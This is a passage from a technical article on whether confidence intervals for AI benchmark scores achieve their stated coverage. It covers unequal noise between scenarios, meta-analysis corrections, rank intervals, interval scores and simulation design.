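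The result is compatible with 95 percent coverage, as the paper says, but also with intervals much wider than necessary. A method with exactly 95 percent coverage would capture the true value in all 50 data sets about 8 percent of the time, and the paper's Wilson interval for the coverage rate runs from 92.9 to 100 percent. The estimates were also biased. The model's central estimate was below the true value in 45 of the 50 data sets, with a median of 0.572. The paper attributes this to deliberately wide priors, which also made the intervals wide enough to contain the true value despite the bias. If more feedback narrowed the intervals faster than it reduced the bias, coverage would fall.

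## When some scenarios are noisier than others

Two scenarios can have the same true score but very different amounts of noise. Suppose a grader marks an agent's work from 0 to 10, and the agent averages 6 in both scenarios. In one, nearly every attempt gets between 5 and 7, while in the other the marks range from 0 to 10. This difference in noise can affect an interval's coverage, depending on how the method estimates the variance and weights the scenarios.

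Pass-or-fail outcomes limit how noisy any scenario can be, because their variance $p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.25. With marks, completion times or costs, noise can differ much more between scenarios.

### When unequal noise does little harm

Take a benchmark whose score is the plain average of its scenario averages. Scenario $s$ has $m_s$ rollouts with noise variance $\sigma_s^2$. If the scenarios are fixed, the score's variance and its natural estimate are

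$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\sigma_s^2}{m_s}, \qquad \widehat{\text{Var}}(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{s_s^2}{m_s},$$

where $s_s^2$ is the sample variance of scenario $s$, with $m_s - 1$ in the denominator. Each sample variance is right on average for its own scenario, so the whole estimate is right on average too, however much the noise differs.

The same holds for the population target. An analyst then usually estimates the variance from the spread of the scenario averages $\bar{y}_s$, and

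$$\text{E}\left[\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(\bar{y}_s-\bar{y})^2\right] = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{m_s}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the score's true variance, with $\tau^2$ again the between-scenario variance. Nothing in the derivation requires the noise to be equal.

### One pooled variance for two groups

Unequal noise causes trouble when a method assumes that every group has the same variance and estimates it from all the groups together. The textbook interval for a difference between two means does this:

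$$s_p^2 = \frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{s_p^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

Suppose marks have a standard deviation of 3 in one scenario and 1 in another. We have 50 observations in total and want an interval for the difference between the two means. We calculated the table using the normal approximation, with the expected value of $s_p^2$ in the formula.

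| | 10 noisy, 40 steady | 40 noisy, 10 steady |
|---|---|---|
| True variance of the difference | 9/10 + 1/40 = 0.925 | 9/40 + 1/10 = 0.325 |
| Pooled variance $s_p^2$ | (9×9 + 39×1)/48 = 2.5 | (39×9 + 9×1)/48 = 7.5 |
| Variance according to the pooled formula | 0.3125 | 0.9375 |
| Pooled standard error divided by the true one | 0.58 | 1.70 |
| Coverage of the 95 percent interval | 75% | 99.9% |

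In the first case, the 40 steady observations get most of the weight in the pooled variance, but nearly all the error in the difference comes from the ten noisy ones. Swapping the group sizes reverses this. With 25 observations in each group, the pooled formula gives exactly the right variance, 0.4.

More data doesn't improve coverage if the proportions stay the same. With 100 noisy and 400 steady observations, coverage is still about 75 percent. The same problem can occur with pass-or-fail data. If an agent has a 50 percent success rate over 100 independent rollouts in one app and 95 percent over 400 in another, a pooled interval for the difference contains the true difference about 80 percent of the time.

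The statistician B. L. Welch's correction keeps the two variances separate and uses a t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1}+\dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}.$$

The degrees of freedom measure how much data the variance estimate effectively rests on. With 10 noisy and 40 steady observations, $\nu$ is about 9.5, barely above the 9 that the noisy group would have alone, and the multiplier is 2.24. With 40 noisy and 10 steady observations, $\nu$ is about 44 and the multiplier is 2.02. Using 1.96 in the first case would reduce coverage to about 92 percent. Welch's interval is an approximation because this is the Behrens–Fisher problem, which has no exact solution.

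By the same idea, an interval for the plain average of many scenarios can be too narrow when one scenario is much noisier than the rest. The degrees of freedom for the average of $S$ fixed scenarios are $(\sum v_s)^2 / \sum [v_s^2/(m_s-1)]$, where $v_s = s_s^2/m_s$. Twenty equally noisy scenarios with five rollouts each give 80 degrees of freedom. If one scenario's standard deviation is ten times the others', the figure falls below 6, because that scenario's five rollouts determine most of the variance estimate. The variance estimate is still right on average, but an interval with a multiplier of 1.96 would cover the true average only about 90 percent of the time.

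### Weighting by precision

An analyst who knows that some scenarios are noisier might want to give them less weight. Meta-analysts do this with studies. If study $i$ has estimate $y_i$ and noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, the inverse-variance weighted mean is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For two studies with standard errors of 1 and 3, the inverse-variance weights are 90 and 10 percent, and the weighted mean has a standard error of 0.95. Equal weights would give 1.58. But the variance formula leaves out the between-study variance $\tau^2$, so the interval is too narrow if the studies' true values differ.

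Held, Hofmann and Pawel (2025), in *A comparison of combined p-value functions for meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 studies, with none, one or two of them ten times as large as the rest. They set $I^2$, the share of the variance that comes from real differences between studies, to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They repeated each of the 60 combinations 20,000 times, so the Monte Carlo standard error of the coverage was at most 0.35 percentage points. The interval that ignores real differences between studies had 95 percent coverage when $I^2$ was 0, but its coverage could fall below 25 percent when $I^2$ was higher.

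The earlier rule explains why coverage gets so low. With equal studies and an $I^2$ of 0.9, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1}$ times the true one, and coverage is 46 percent. If one study in five is ten times larger than the others, it gets 71 percent of the weight. The pooled mean then depends mostly on that study's true effect, but the formula treats it as a precise estimate of the average effect across studies. The rule predicts 21 percent coverage in this case.

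### The Hartung–Knapp correction

The standard remedy, the DerSimonian–Laird method, estimates $\tau^2$ and uses the weights $1/(\sigma_i^2+\hat\tau^2)$, which become nearly equal when studies differ a lot. But it keeps the multiplier of 1.96 and treats $\hat\tau^2$ as exact. According to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), this can make intervals too narrow when there are few studies or large differences between them.

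The Hartung–Knapp correction (also called Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman) keeps the weighted mean but estimates its variance from how far the $k$ studies actually lie from it:

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}_{\text{HK}}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(y_i-\hat\mu)^2}{(k-1)\sum_i w_i}.$$

The interval takes its multiplier from the t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. When all the weights are equal, it is the ordinary t interval for the study averages, calculated the same way as for a plain average of scenarios.

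*The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014) compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated series of trials per setting. The true treatment effect was always zero, so a false positive at the 5 percent level means that the 95 percent interval missed the truth. Coverage is therefore 100 percent minus the reported error rate. The ranges below are for continuous outcomes and cover different trial sizes and values of $I^2$ from 0.25 to 0.9.

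| Trials | DerSimonian–Laird, equal sizes | Hartung–Knapp, equal sizes | DerSimonian–Laird, one trial 10 times larger | Hartung–Knapp, one trial 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5–94.1% | 94.4–95.3% | 77.9–86.3% | 89.3–92.9% |
| 5 | 87.3–94.3% | 94.5–95.3% | 85.5–88.4% | 90.1–94.7% |
| 10 | 91.2–94.4% | 94.4–95.2% | 90.0–91.5% | 91.2–94.7% |
| 20 | 93.4–94.4% | 94.7–95.4% | 92.2–93.1% | 92.8–95.1% |

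When trials are equal in size, the DerSimonian–Laird shortfall in coverage comes mostly from using 1.96 as the multiplier. A t statistic with two, four or nine degrees of freedom falls within 1.96 of zero about 81, 88 or 92 percent of the time, close to the lowest coverage for three, five and ten trials. Hartung–Knapp fixes the multiplier, but doesn't fully correct coverage when there are only a few trials of very unequal size. Held and colleagues found the same pattern.

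The choice between DerSimonian–Laird and Hartung–Knapp often matters in practice. IntHout and colleagues reanalysed 689 medical meta-analyses from Cochrane, and 79 of the 315 results that were significant with DerSimonian–Laird were not significant with Hartung–Knapp. Nobody knows which of those 79 effects were real, so the count shows only how much the conclusions depend on the method.

When there are few studies, intervals with better coverage are wider. Held and colleagues reanalysed seven trials of corticosteroids for COVID-19 and estimated $\tau^2$ to be almost zero. The DerSimonian–Laird interval was 0.43 wide on the log-odds scale, and the Hartung–Knapp interval was 0.58 wide. Most of the extra width comes from the t multiplier, which is 2.45 for seven studies.

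Hartung–Knapp can also produce the narrower of the two intervals if a few studies happen to agree closely. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) describes a modification that prevents the correction from reducing the variance. In simulations reported in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification for random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, the modified version was rather conservative with few studies, but its error rate never rose much above the nominal rate, even when study sizes were very unequal.

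Bayesian methods handle the same uncertainty about $\tau^2$ through a prior. In the simulations of *Bayesian Random-Effects Meta-Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, coverage was close to 95 percent when the prior for the differences between trials matched their real size. It was too high when the prior implied larger differences than there were, and too low when it implied smaller ones.

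Precision weighting has a further problem on pass-or-fail benchmarks, because a scenario's noise depends on its success rate. For two scenarios with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 and five rollouts each, the plain average is 0.70, but weighting by $1/[p(1-p)]$ gives 0.79 because the easier scenario is less noisy. Adding the variance between the two rates, 0.04, to each noise variance lowers the weighted mean only to 0.74. A scenario that the agent passes every time has an estimated variance of zero and would get infinite weight. Hartung–Knapp corrects only the width of the interval, so on a large benchmark the interval could narrow around the wrong value. Equal weights give a less precise estimate but keep the intended target.

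### An upper bound that assumes equal noise

Unequal noise is harder to handle when the target is a ratio of variances. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, study numbers that change when a model is retrained, such as a score for how difficult a training image is for the model. The reliability of such a number is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between images rather than from the training run. For an average of $K$ runs, it is $\rho_K = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2/K)$, which for a single run is the intraclass correlation. Li and Ni use reliability to correct correlations between two difficulty scores. To avoid correcting too much, they need an upper bound that is at or above the true reliability 90 percent of the time.

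Let MSW be the average variance within images and MSB be $K$ times the variance of the image averages. The estimated reliability is $\hat\rho_K = 1 - \text{MSW}/\text{MSB}$. If the true values and the noise are normal, and every image has the same noise variance, then $(1-\hat\rho_K)/(1-\rho_K)$ follows an F distribution exactly. The bound is therefore

$$u = 1-\frac{1-\hat\rho_K}{q},$$

where $q$ is the value that this F distribution exceeds 10 percent of the time.

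Li and Ni tested the bound on simulated data in which noise grew with the true value. They measured this relationship with a rank correlation, which is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if the noisier unit always has the higher value. Up to a correlation of about 0.5, the bound's coverage was 88 to 90 percent. At the strongest setting, slightly above 0.74, coverage fell to 81 to 84 percent, so the bound missed nearly twice as often as it should. That setting is realistic, because one of their real difficulty scores, on the image collection CIFAR-10, had a correlation of 0.74.

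A likely reason is that MSW varies more under unequal noise than the F distribution implies. With normal noise, the variance of MSW is proportional to the average of $\sigma_i^4$. If half the units have a noise variance of 0.2 and half have 1.8, the average noise variance is 1, but the average squared noise variance is 1.64. MSW then has 64 percent more variance than it would with equal noise, which the method assumes, and adding units doesn't reduce that percentage.

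In a second simulation with strong differences in noise, the F bound covered 79 percent of the time. A cluster bootstrap over the units gave a wider bound that covered 87 percent of the time, but it slightly under-covered when the noise was equal. Li and Ni therefore use the F bound by default and take the larger of the two bounds when the rank correlation is stronger than 0.5 in either direction. The larger bound must cover at least as often as either one alone, but they didn't measure its coverage. The correlation check can also miss the problem when reliability is low, because on real data it has to use the observed averages instead of the true values, and noise in those averages weakens the correlation.

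### Intervals for ranks

Leaderboards report ranks as well as scores, and a rank can change abruptly when two scores are close. In *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, Chandra and Xie (2025) build intervals for ranks by repeatedly simulating noise and keeping the rankings that are compatible with both the data and a plausible noise draw. To test these intervals under unequal noise, they simulated 20 normal populations modelled on hospitals that differ in how well their patients' diabetes is controlled. They generated 1,000 data sets, with 1,500 noise draws for each.

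The 95 percent intervals covered the true rank between 94.4 and 98.6 percent of the time, depending on the hospital. Coverage was highest at the two ends of the table and lowest in the middle. Chandra and Xie attribute this to middle-ranked hospitals having close competitors on both sides, while hospitals at the top or bottom can move in only one direction.

The coverage figures are weak evidence for the exact pattern across hospitals. From the 13th hospital to the 20th, coverage rises by exactly 0.6 points with each hospital, from 94.4 to 98.6 percent. With 1,000 data sets, each figure has a Monte Carlo standard error of about 0.4 to 0.7 points, so raw simulation results would almost certainly be less regular. The number of hospitals with coverage below 95 percent is also inconsistent, with four in the text and two in the table.

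The simulation also has no matching condition with equal variances, so it can't separate the effect of unequal noise from the method's general tendency to over-cover. The paper doesn't report how long the intervals were in this simulation. In another of its simulations, which ranked 16 populations by their 75th percentiles, coverage was 97.8 to 98.9 percent, but the intervals averaged 9.4 ranks long.

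## What a good coverage result does not show

A method that ignores the data can still pass any coverage test. For example, a method that reports the whole range from 0 to 100 percent with probability 0.95, and an empty interval otherwise, has exactly 95 percent coverage for every model, every benchmark and any amount of variation between scenarios.

Statisticians compare other methods with this construction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) is a text on prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. It proves that when cases vary continuously, any method that guarantees 95 percent coverage for each individual case, whatever distribution the data come from, is as uninformative as this construction. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a version without randomness as a baseline. At 95 percent, that version would output 19 infinite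 sets and one empty set in every cycle of 20.

### Scoring width and misses together

The useless method is easy to identify from its average interval width, which is 95 points. Researchers also use width to compare serious methods. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) replayed real results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, and its method gave narrower nominal 95 percent intervals than a uniform baseline for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6 percent. But narrower intervals are better only if they still cover the true value, and a method can improve on another's width while having worse coverage.

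Forecasters combine the two in the interval score, also called the Winkler score. For a 95 percent interval from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $\theta$, it is

$$\text{IS} = (u-l) + 40\,(l-\theta)\,\mathbf{1}(\theta<l) + 40\,(\theta-u)\,\mathbf{1}(\theta>u),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. If the true score is 48, an interval from 40 to 50 gets 10 points. An interval from 40 to 46 gets 6 for its width plus 40 × 2 for missing by two points, which makes 86.

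The factor of 40 is $2/\alpha$ with $\alpha = 0.05$, and it determines which width gives the lowest average score. Moving both limits outward by 0.1 points adds 0.2 to the score in every repetition and subtracts 4 in each repetition where the interval misses. These effects balance, and the average score is lowest, when 5 percent of intervals miss.

The table uses the earlier benchmark as an example, with 100 scenarios, five rollouts each and an intraclass correlation of 0.25. Its score has a true standard error of about 3.2 points. The table gives average values in percentage points, calculated with the normal approximation for a true score of 50 percent. The last row counts an empty interval as the single point 0.

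| Method | Coverage | Width | Penalty for misses | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive interval | 83% | 8.8 | 9.6 | 18.3 |
| Correct width | 95% | 12.4 | 2.4 | 14.8 |
| Twice the correct width | over 99.9% | 24.8 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| Whole range or nothing | 95% | 95 | 100 | 195 |

Despite its poor coverage, the naive interval scores better than the one that is twice as wide as necessary. With 20 rollouts per scenario, the naive interval scores worse, at 29.4 against 21.0. The ranking also changes in the appendix of D'Oro and colleagues, where the full bootstrap reached 100 percent coverage with very wide intervals. By the same approximation, the full bootstrap's interval score is about 6 points when scenarios don't differ, which is worse than the score of about 2 for the bootstrap that resamples only rollouts. When scenarios differ mildly, the full bootstrap scores better, at 6.5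 against about 8.

*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (Hofer and Held, 2022) uses the score to compare eleven intervals for a single success rate. When the score was averaged evenly over all true rates, the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did best, followed by Wilson and Agresti–Coull, and the Wald interval came last. With more weight on rates near 0 and 1, the Jeffreys interval came first at ten attempts and Wilson came fourth. The ranking therefore depends on which models the evaluator expects to test.

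The score is harder to justify for confidence intervals than for forecasts. A forecaster minimizes the expected score by reporting the true 2.5 and 97.5 percent points of the outcome's distribution, but a benchmark's true score is a fixed number with no such distribution. Hofer and Held write that the theory needs more work. The penalty rate of 40 is also a convention, so an evaluator for whom a miss is much worse than a wide interval could reasonably prefer the third row of the table to the first.

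### Averages that hide the best and worst models

Average coverage can be right even when coverage is poor for the models people care about. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) shows this for methods that estimate many groups at once and pull each estimate towards the overall average.

Hoff's example also works for a leaderboard. Suppose the models' true scores are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. The ordinary interval extends 9.8 points to each side of the measured score. The empirical Bayes interval is centred halfway between the measured score and 50, and extends only 6.9 points to each side.

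| True score | Ordinary interval | Empirical Bayes interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99% |
| 55 | 95% | 96% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |
| 65 | 95% | 41% |

Averaged across all models, both methods' intervals contain the true score 95 percent of the time. But the second method's interval usually misses the true score of an outstanding model, because the method treats part of that model's lead as luck. In Hoff's examples, the outliers are students with low ability and counties with high radon levels.

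Intervals of this kind can have low average coverage if the true values aren't normally distributed. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) presents a version with average coverage of at least 95 percent for any distribution of true values. Because the guarantee applies only to the average, coverage can still be below 95 percent for the model with a true score of 65.

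Intervals can borrow information from other groups and still have 95 percent coverage for each group. Hoff describes intervals that do this by using the other groups' data only to decide how to divide the 5 percent of misses between the two sides of the interval. On radon measurements from 82 counties, these intervals were narrower than ordinary ones in 77 counties, and the ordinary ones were 30 percent wider on average.

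The strictest summary is minimum coverage, the lowest coverage at any true value or in any tested condition. This is a harsh standard for pass-or-fail data, because even the Wilson interval's coverage drops over narrow ranges of success rates. Hofer and Held also plot coverage averaged over nearby success rates, which smooths out these drops but still shows when a method has low coverage for all high-scoring models. Minimum coverage is also noisy when estimated by simulation. If a method's true coverage is 95 percent in each of 64 conditions, and each condition is simulated 200 times, the lowest estimate will typically be about 91 percent. Rerunning the worst condition with new random numbers shows whether the shortfall is real.

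Reports on real evaluations often pool their results, which can hide poor coverage in individual cases. *CELEUS* (2026) tests a method that keeps collecting answers until the interval is 5 points wide. Its miss rates are below 5 percent on every dataset, but each rate is pooled over several pairs of models. If nine pairs had miss rates of 2 percent and a tenth had 15 percent, the pooled rate would be 3.3 percent. Wu and colleagues also plot coverage separately for each model on MMLU-Pro, which would reveal such an outlier.

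Coverage can also depend on something the evaluator sees, such as the interval itself. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, call ordinary coverage checks "relatively weak" because opposite errors can cancel. They check coverage separately among forecasts that gave the same interval. The Wald interval fails this test. With 30 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model gets everything right or everything wrong in 6.5 percent of benchmarks. The interval then has zero width and always misses. Overall, the method misses in 12.5 percent of benchmarks, and about half of those misses are zero-width intervals, which the evaluator can recognize.

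Picking a winner has a similar effect. Suppose ten models are equally good and their scores have independent errors. Each model's 95 percent interval has the right coverage, but the interval of whichever model comes first contains its true score only 78 percent of the time ($0.975^{10}$). Nearly all the intervals that miss lie above the true score. Chandra and Xie describe earlier work on this "winner's curse" that constructs intervals with the right coverage for the winner. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns that methods validated in isolation can fail in combination, and it tests its software's whole analysis as well as the separate parts.

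### Misses on one side

A 95 percent interval is normally meant to miss 2.5 percent of the time on each side. Allen and colleagues make this part of their definition of a calibrated interval, but a coverage rate alone doesn't show whether the misses are split this way.

Anglin counted optimistic and pessimistic misses for the percentile bootstrap at true success rates of 50 percent and above. Most were optimistic, with the whole interval above the true rate. This problem was worst with fewer than 50 texts or a true rate above 80 percent. With two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures added, the misses were often pessimistic, and coverage sometimes dropped as low as 25 percent at true rates of 90 and 95 percent. With one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure added, the misses were roughly balanced, except in small samples at a true rate of 95 percent, where they were mostly pessimistic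 but still occurred less than 5 percent of the time.

Coverage does not show whether the intervals that miss the true success rate are too high or too low, which matters when someone uses only one limit. Suppose a company will deploy an agent only if the lower limit of its 95 percent interval is above 90 percent. With 95 percent coverage, an agent whose true rate is exactly 90 percent passes 2.5 percent of the time if the misses are split evenly between too high and too low, but 5 percent of the time if they are all too high.

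A coverage study can count the intervals that fall above the true value and those that fall below it from the same repetitions, but it needs enough repetitions to detect an imbalance. A method with exactly 95% coverage produces about ten misses in 200 repetitions. A split of ten to zero would be strong evidence of imbalance, while seven to three could easily be chance.

### Results that belong to the simulator

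Every coverage rate from a simulation depends on the data-generating mechanism. Morris and colleagues advise asking whether the mechanism favours certain methods and how its author can justify it. In their review of medical statistics articles, 69 of the 97 simulation studies that generated data from a parametric model took none of their parameter values from real data.

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) show how much freedom this leaves. They invented a prediction method that they expected to have no advantage, and a preregistered simulation confirmed that it performed almost identically to its closest established competitor. They then made it look superior by changing the data-generating mechanism, removing that competitor and reporting only the favourable conditions. The new mechanism added a nonlinear effect and conditions where few variables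 mattered. Their experiment concerned prediction accuracy, but anyone designing a coverage study also chooses the mechanism, the competitors and which conditions to report.

A simulation can unintentionally favour a method by sharing its assumptions. A Bayesian interval does well on data drawn from its own prior, as in the basic experiment of Bowyer and colleagues. A bootstrap over scenarios does well when the simulator draws scenarios independently, as the bootstrap assumes. If real scenarios share a faulty login screen, their results are not independent, and neither the bootstrap nor the simulation accounts for this.

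D'Oro and colleagues take their simulator's parameters from real DigiWorld results. This makes the test more relevant but partly circular, because the assumptions used to check the benchmark's intervals come from the benchmark itself. Any error in estimating the spread between scenarios is carried into the simulator.

A wrong value in the simulator hardly affects the coverage of a cluster bootstrap, because the bootstrap estimates the spread again from each simulated data set. It has a larger effect on a method tuned to the simulator. Suppose an evaluator calibrates a simulator to a correlation of 0.25 with five rollouts per scenario, finds 83 percent coverage for the naive interval, and widens the interval by 41 percent to reach 95 percent coverage. If the real correlation is 0.6, the widened interval covers only about 87 percent of the time.

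In *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, the economists Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018) tested whether simulations fitted to a data set can identify the best estimator for that data set. They used data from a job-training programme with random assignment, where they knew how the candidate estimators actually performed. The fitted simulations were often worse than random choice at finding the estimator with the least bias. In artificial examples where the simulation missed features such as unequal noise, it picked the better of two estimators less than 3 percent of the time.

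These results are less discouraging for interval widths, because the fitted simulations reproduced the estimators' variances better than their biases. The simulations also did better than chance on mean squared error, which combines variance and bias. But a simple bootstrap did at least as well. Advani and colleagues suggest varying the simulation's parameters, such as the sample size and how unequal the noise is, to see what affects performance.

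### Stress tests and held-out runs

Varying the conditions also reveals errors that cancel, such as the hierarchical bootstrap's missing variance with few scenarios and its double-counted rollout noise. The earlier formula gives this bootstrap's average estimated variance divided by the true variance, here for 20 rollouts per scenario:

| Correlation | 5 scenarios | 20 scenarios | 100 scenarios |
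|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A study with only 20 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5 would not reveal the two faults. Both affect the standard error and they offset each other, so comparing the method's standard errors with the real variation wouldn't reveal them either. Nor would bias-eliminated coverage, because the score is unbiased. The faults show only when the number of scenarios or the correlation changes.

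Morris and colleagues recommend varying such factors together and sometimes using unrealistic conditions to "stretch a method to breaking point". When testing every combination would take too long, they suggest varying one factor at a time, predicting the result for an extreme combination, and then running that combination. If the prediction is wrong, the factors interact and need more study. For benchmarks, the shape of the distribution of scenario offsets should vary too, because a normal distribution is a poor model of an agent that nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails the rest.

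A stress test still can't include a dependence that nobody thought of, so it helps to check intervals against real runs that the method hasn't seen. An evaluator can hold out some scenarios, compute the interval from the others and see whether it contains the held-out score. As with a rerun of the whole benchmark, the correct rate is below 95 percent. If the held-out part has $k$ times as many scenarios, a good interval should contain its score with probability

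$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+1/k}}\right)-1,$$

which is 83 percent for two equal halves and 92 percent for $k = 4$. An interval from 77 of DigiWorld's 387 scenarios should therefore contain the score on the other 310 about 92 percent of the time.

The split has to keep each scenario's rollouts together, or the two parts will share scenarios and look too similar. Repeating the split thousands of times doesn't give thousands of independent tests, because every split reuses the same scenarios. If all the scenarios share a fault, both parts will have it too. Real data can still contradict a simulation, as the police photographs did for Fogliato and colleagues.

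### Whether better coverage improves decisions

A good coverage result does not show how much a wrong interval matters. D'Oro and colleagues try to measure this with what they call deployment regret. They compare Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on each DigiWorld app. An app's expected regret is the probability of picking the worse model, multiplied by the true gap between the two models on that app. They estimate the probability from 500 split-half simulations with one configuration per scenario.

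The imagined user deploys whichever model is significantly better under a given interval method. Total expected regret is 9.8 percent with Wald intervals and 6.0 percent with the hierarchical bootstrap. The bootstrap total is lower because three apps no longer show a significant difference, so their 3.8 percent is left out of the total.

This reduction assumes that withholding judgement has no downside. A user who needs an agent for those three apps still has to choose one. If the user picks the model with the higher score anyway, the full 3.8 percent returns. Tossing a coin may be worse. Suppose the true gap is 4 points and the higher-scoring model is the wrong choice 30 percent of the time. Following the score then has an expected regret of 1.2 points, compared with 2 points for tossing a coin. The user can avoid the regret only by collecting more data before choosing, which has its own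 drawbacks.

Wider intervals never score worse on this measure. The method that reports either the whole range or an empty interval would have zero regret if users treated an empty interval as no evidence, because they would never declare a winner. So the analysis can show that overconfident intervals lead to bad choices, but it can't show that the hierarchical bootstrap has the right width. A fairer comparison would also penalize wider intervals for failing to detect real differences.

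The size of the effect is uncertain too. D'Oro and colleagues say the 3.8 percent is similar to the gap between neighbouring frontier models on current benchmarks. If the total is a sum over apps, as the definition suggests, it averages about 0.25 points for each of the 15 apps, much less than that gap. Each half of the data also has only about 13 scenarios per app, so the worse model comes out ahead more often than it would in the full benchmark.

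If two models cost the same, nothing else is known about them, and the choice can't wait, the model with the higher score is the better bet, however wide the intervals are. The intervals matter when there is something to weigh against the apparent lead, such as the cost of switching from a model already in use, a required minimum score, or the option of running more tests.

Intervals for each model's score may have good coverage and still not show whether two models differ. Suppose two models' scores each have a standard error of 3 points. Their 95 percent intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 11.8 points apart. But if both models attempt the same scenarios and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, a gap of 4.6 points is statistically significant. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* therefore recommends intervals for the differences between models.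 These intervals need their own coverage test. In this example, an interval for the difference that treated the two scores as independent would be 1.8 times too wide, even if the interval for each score had perfect coverage.
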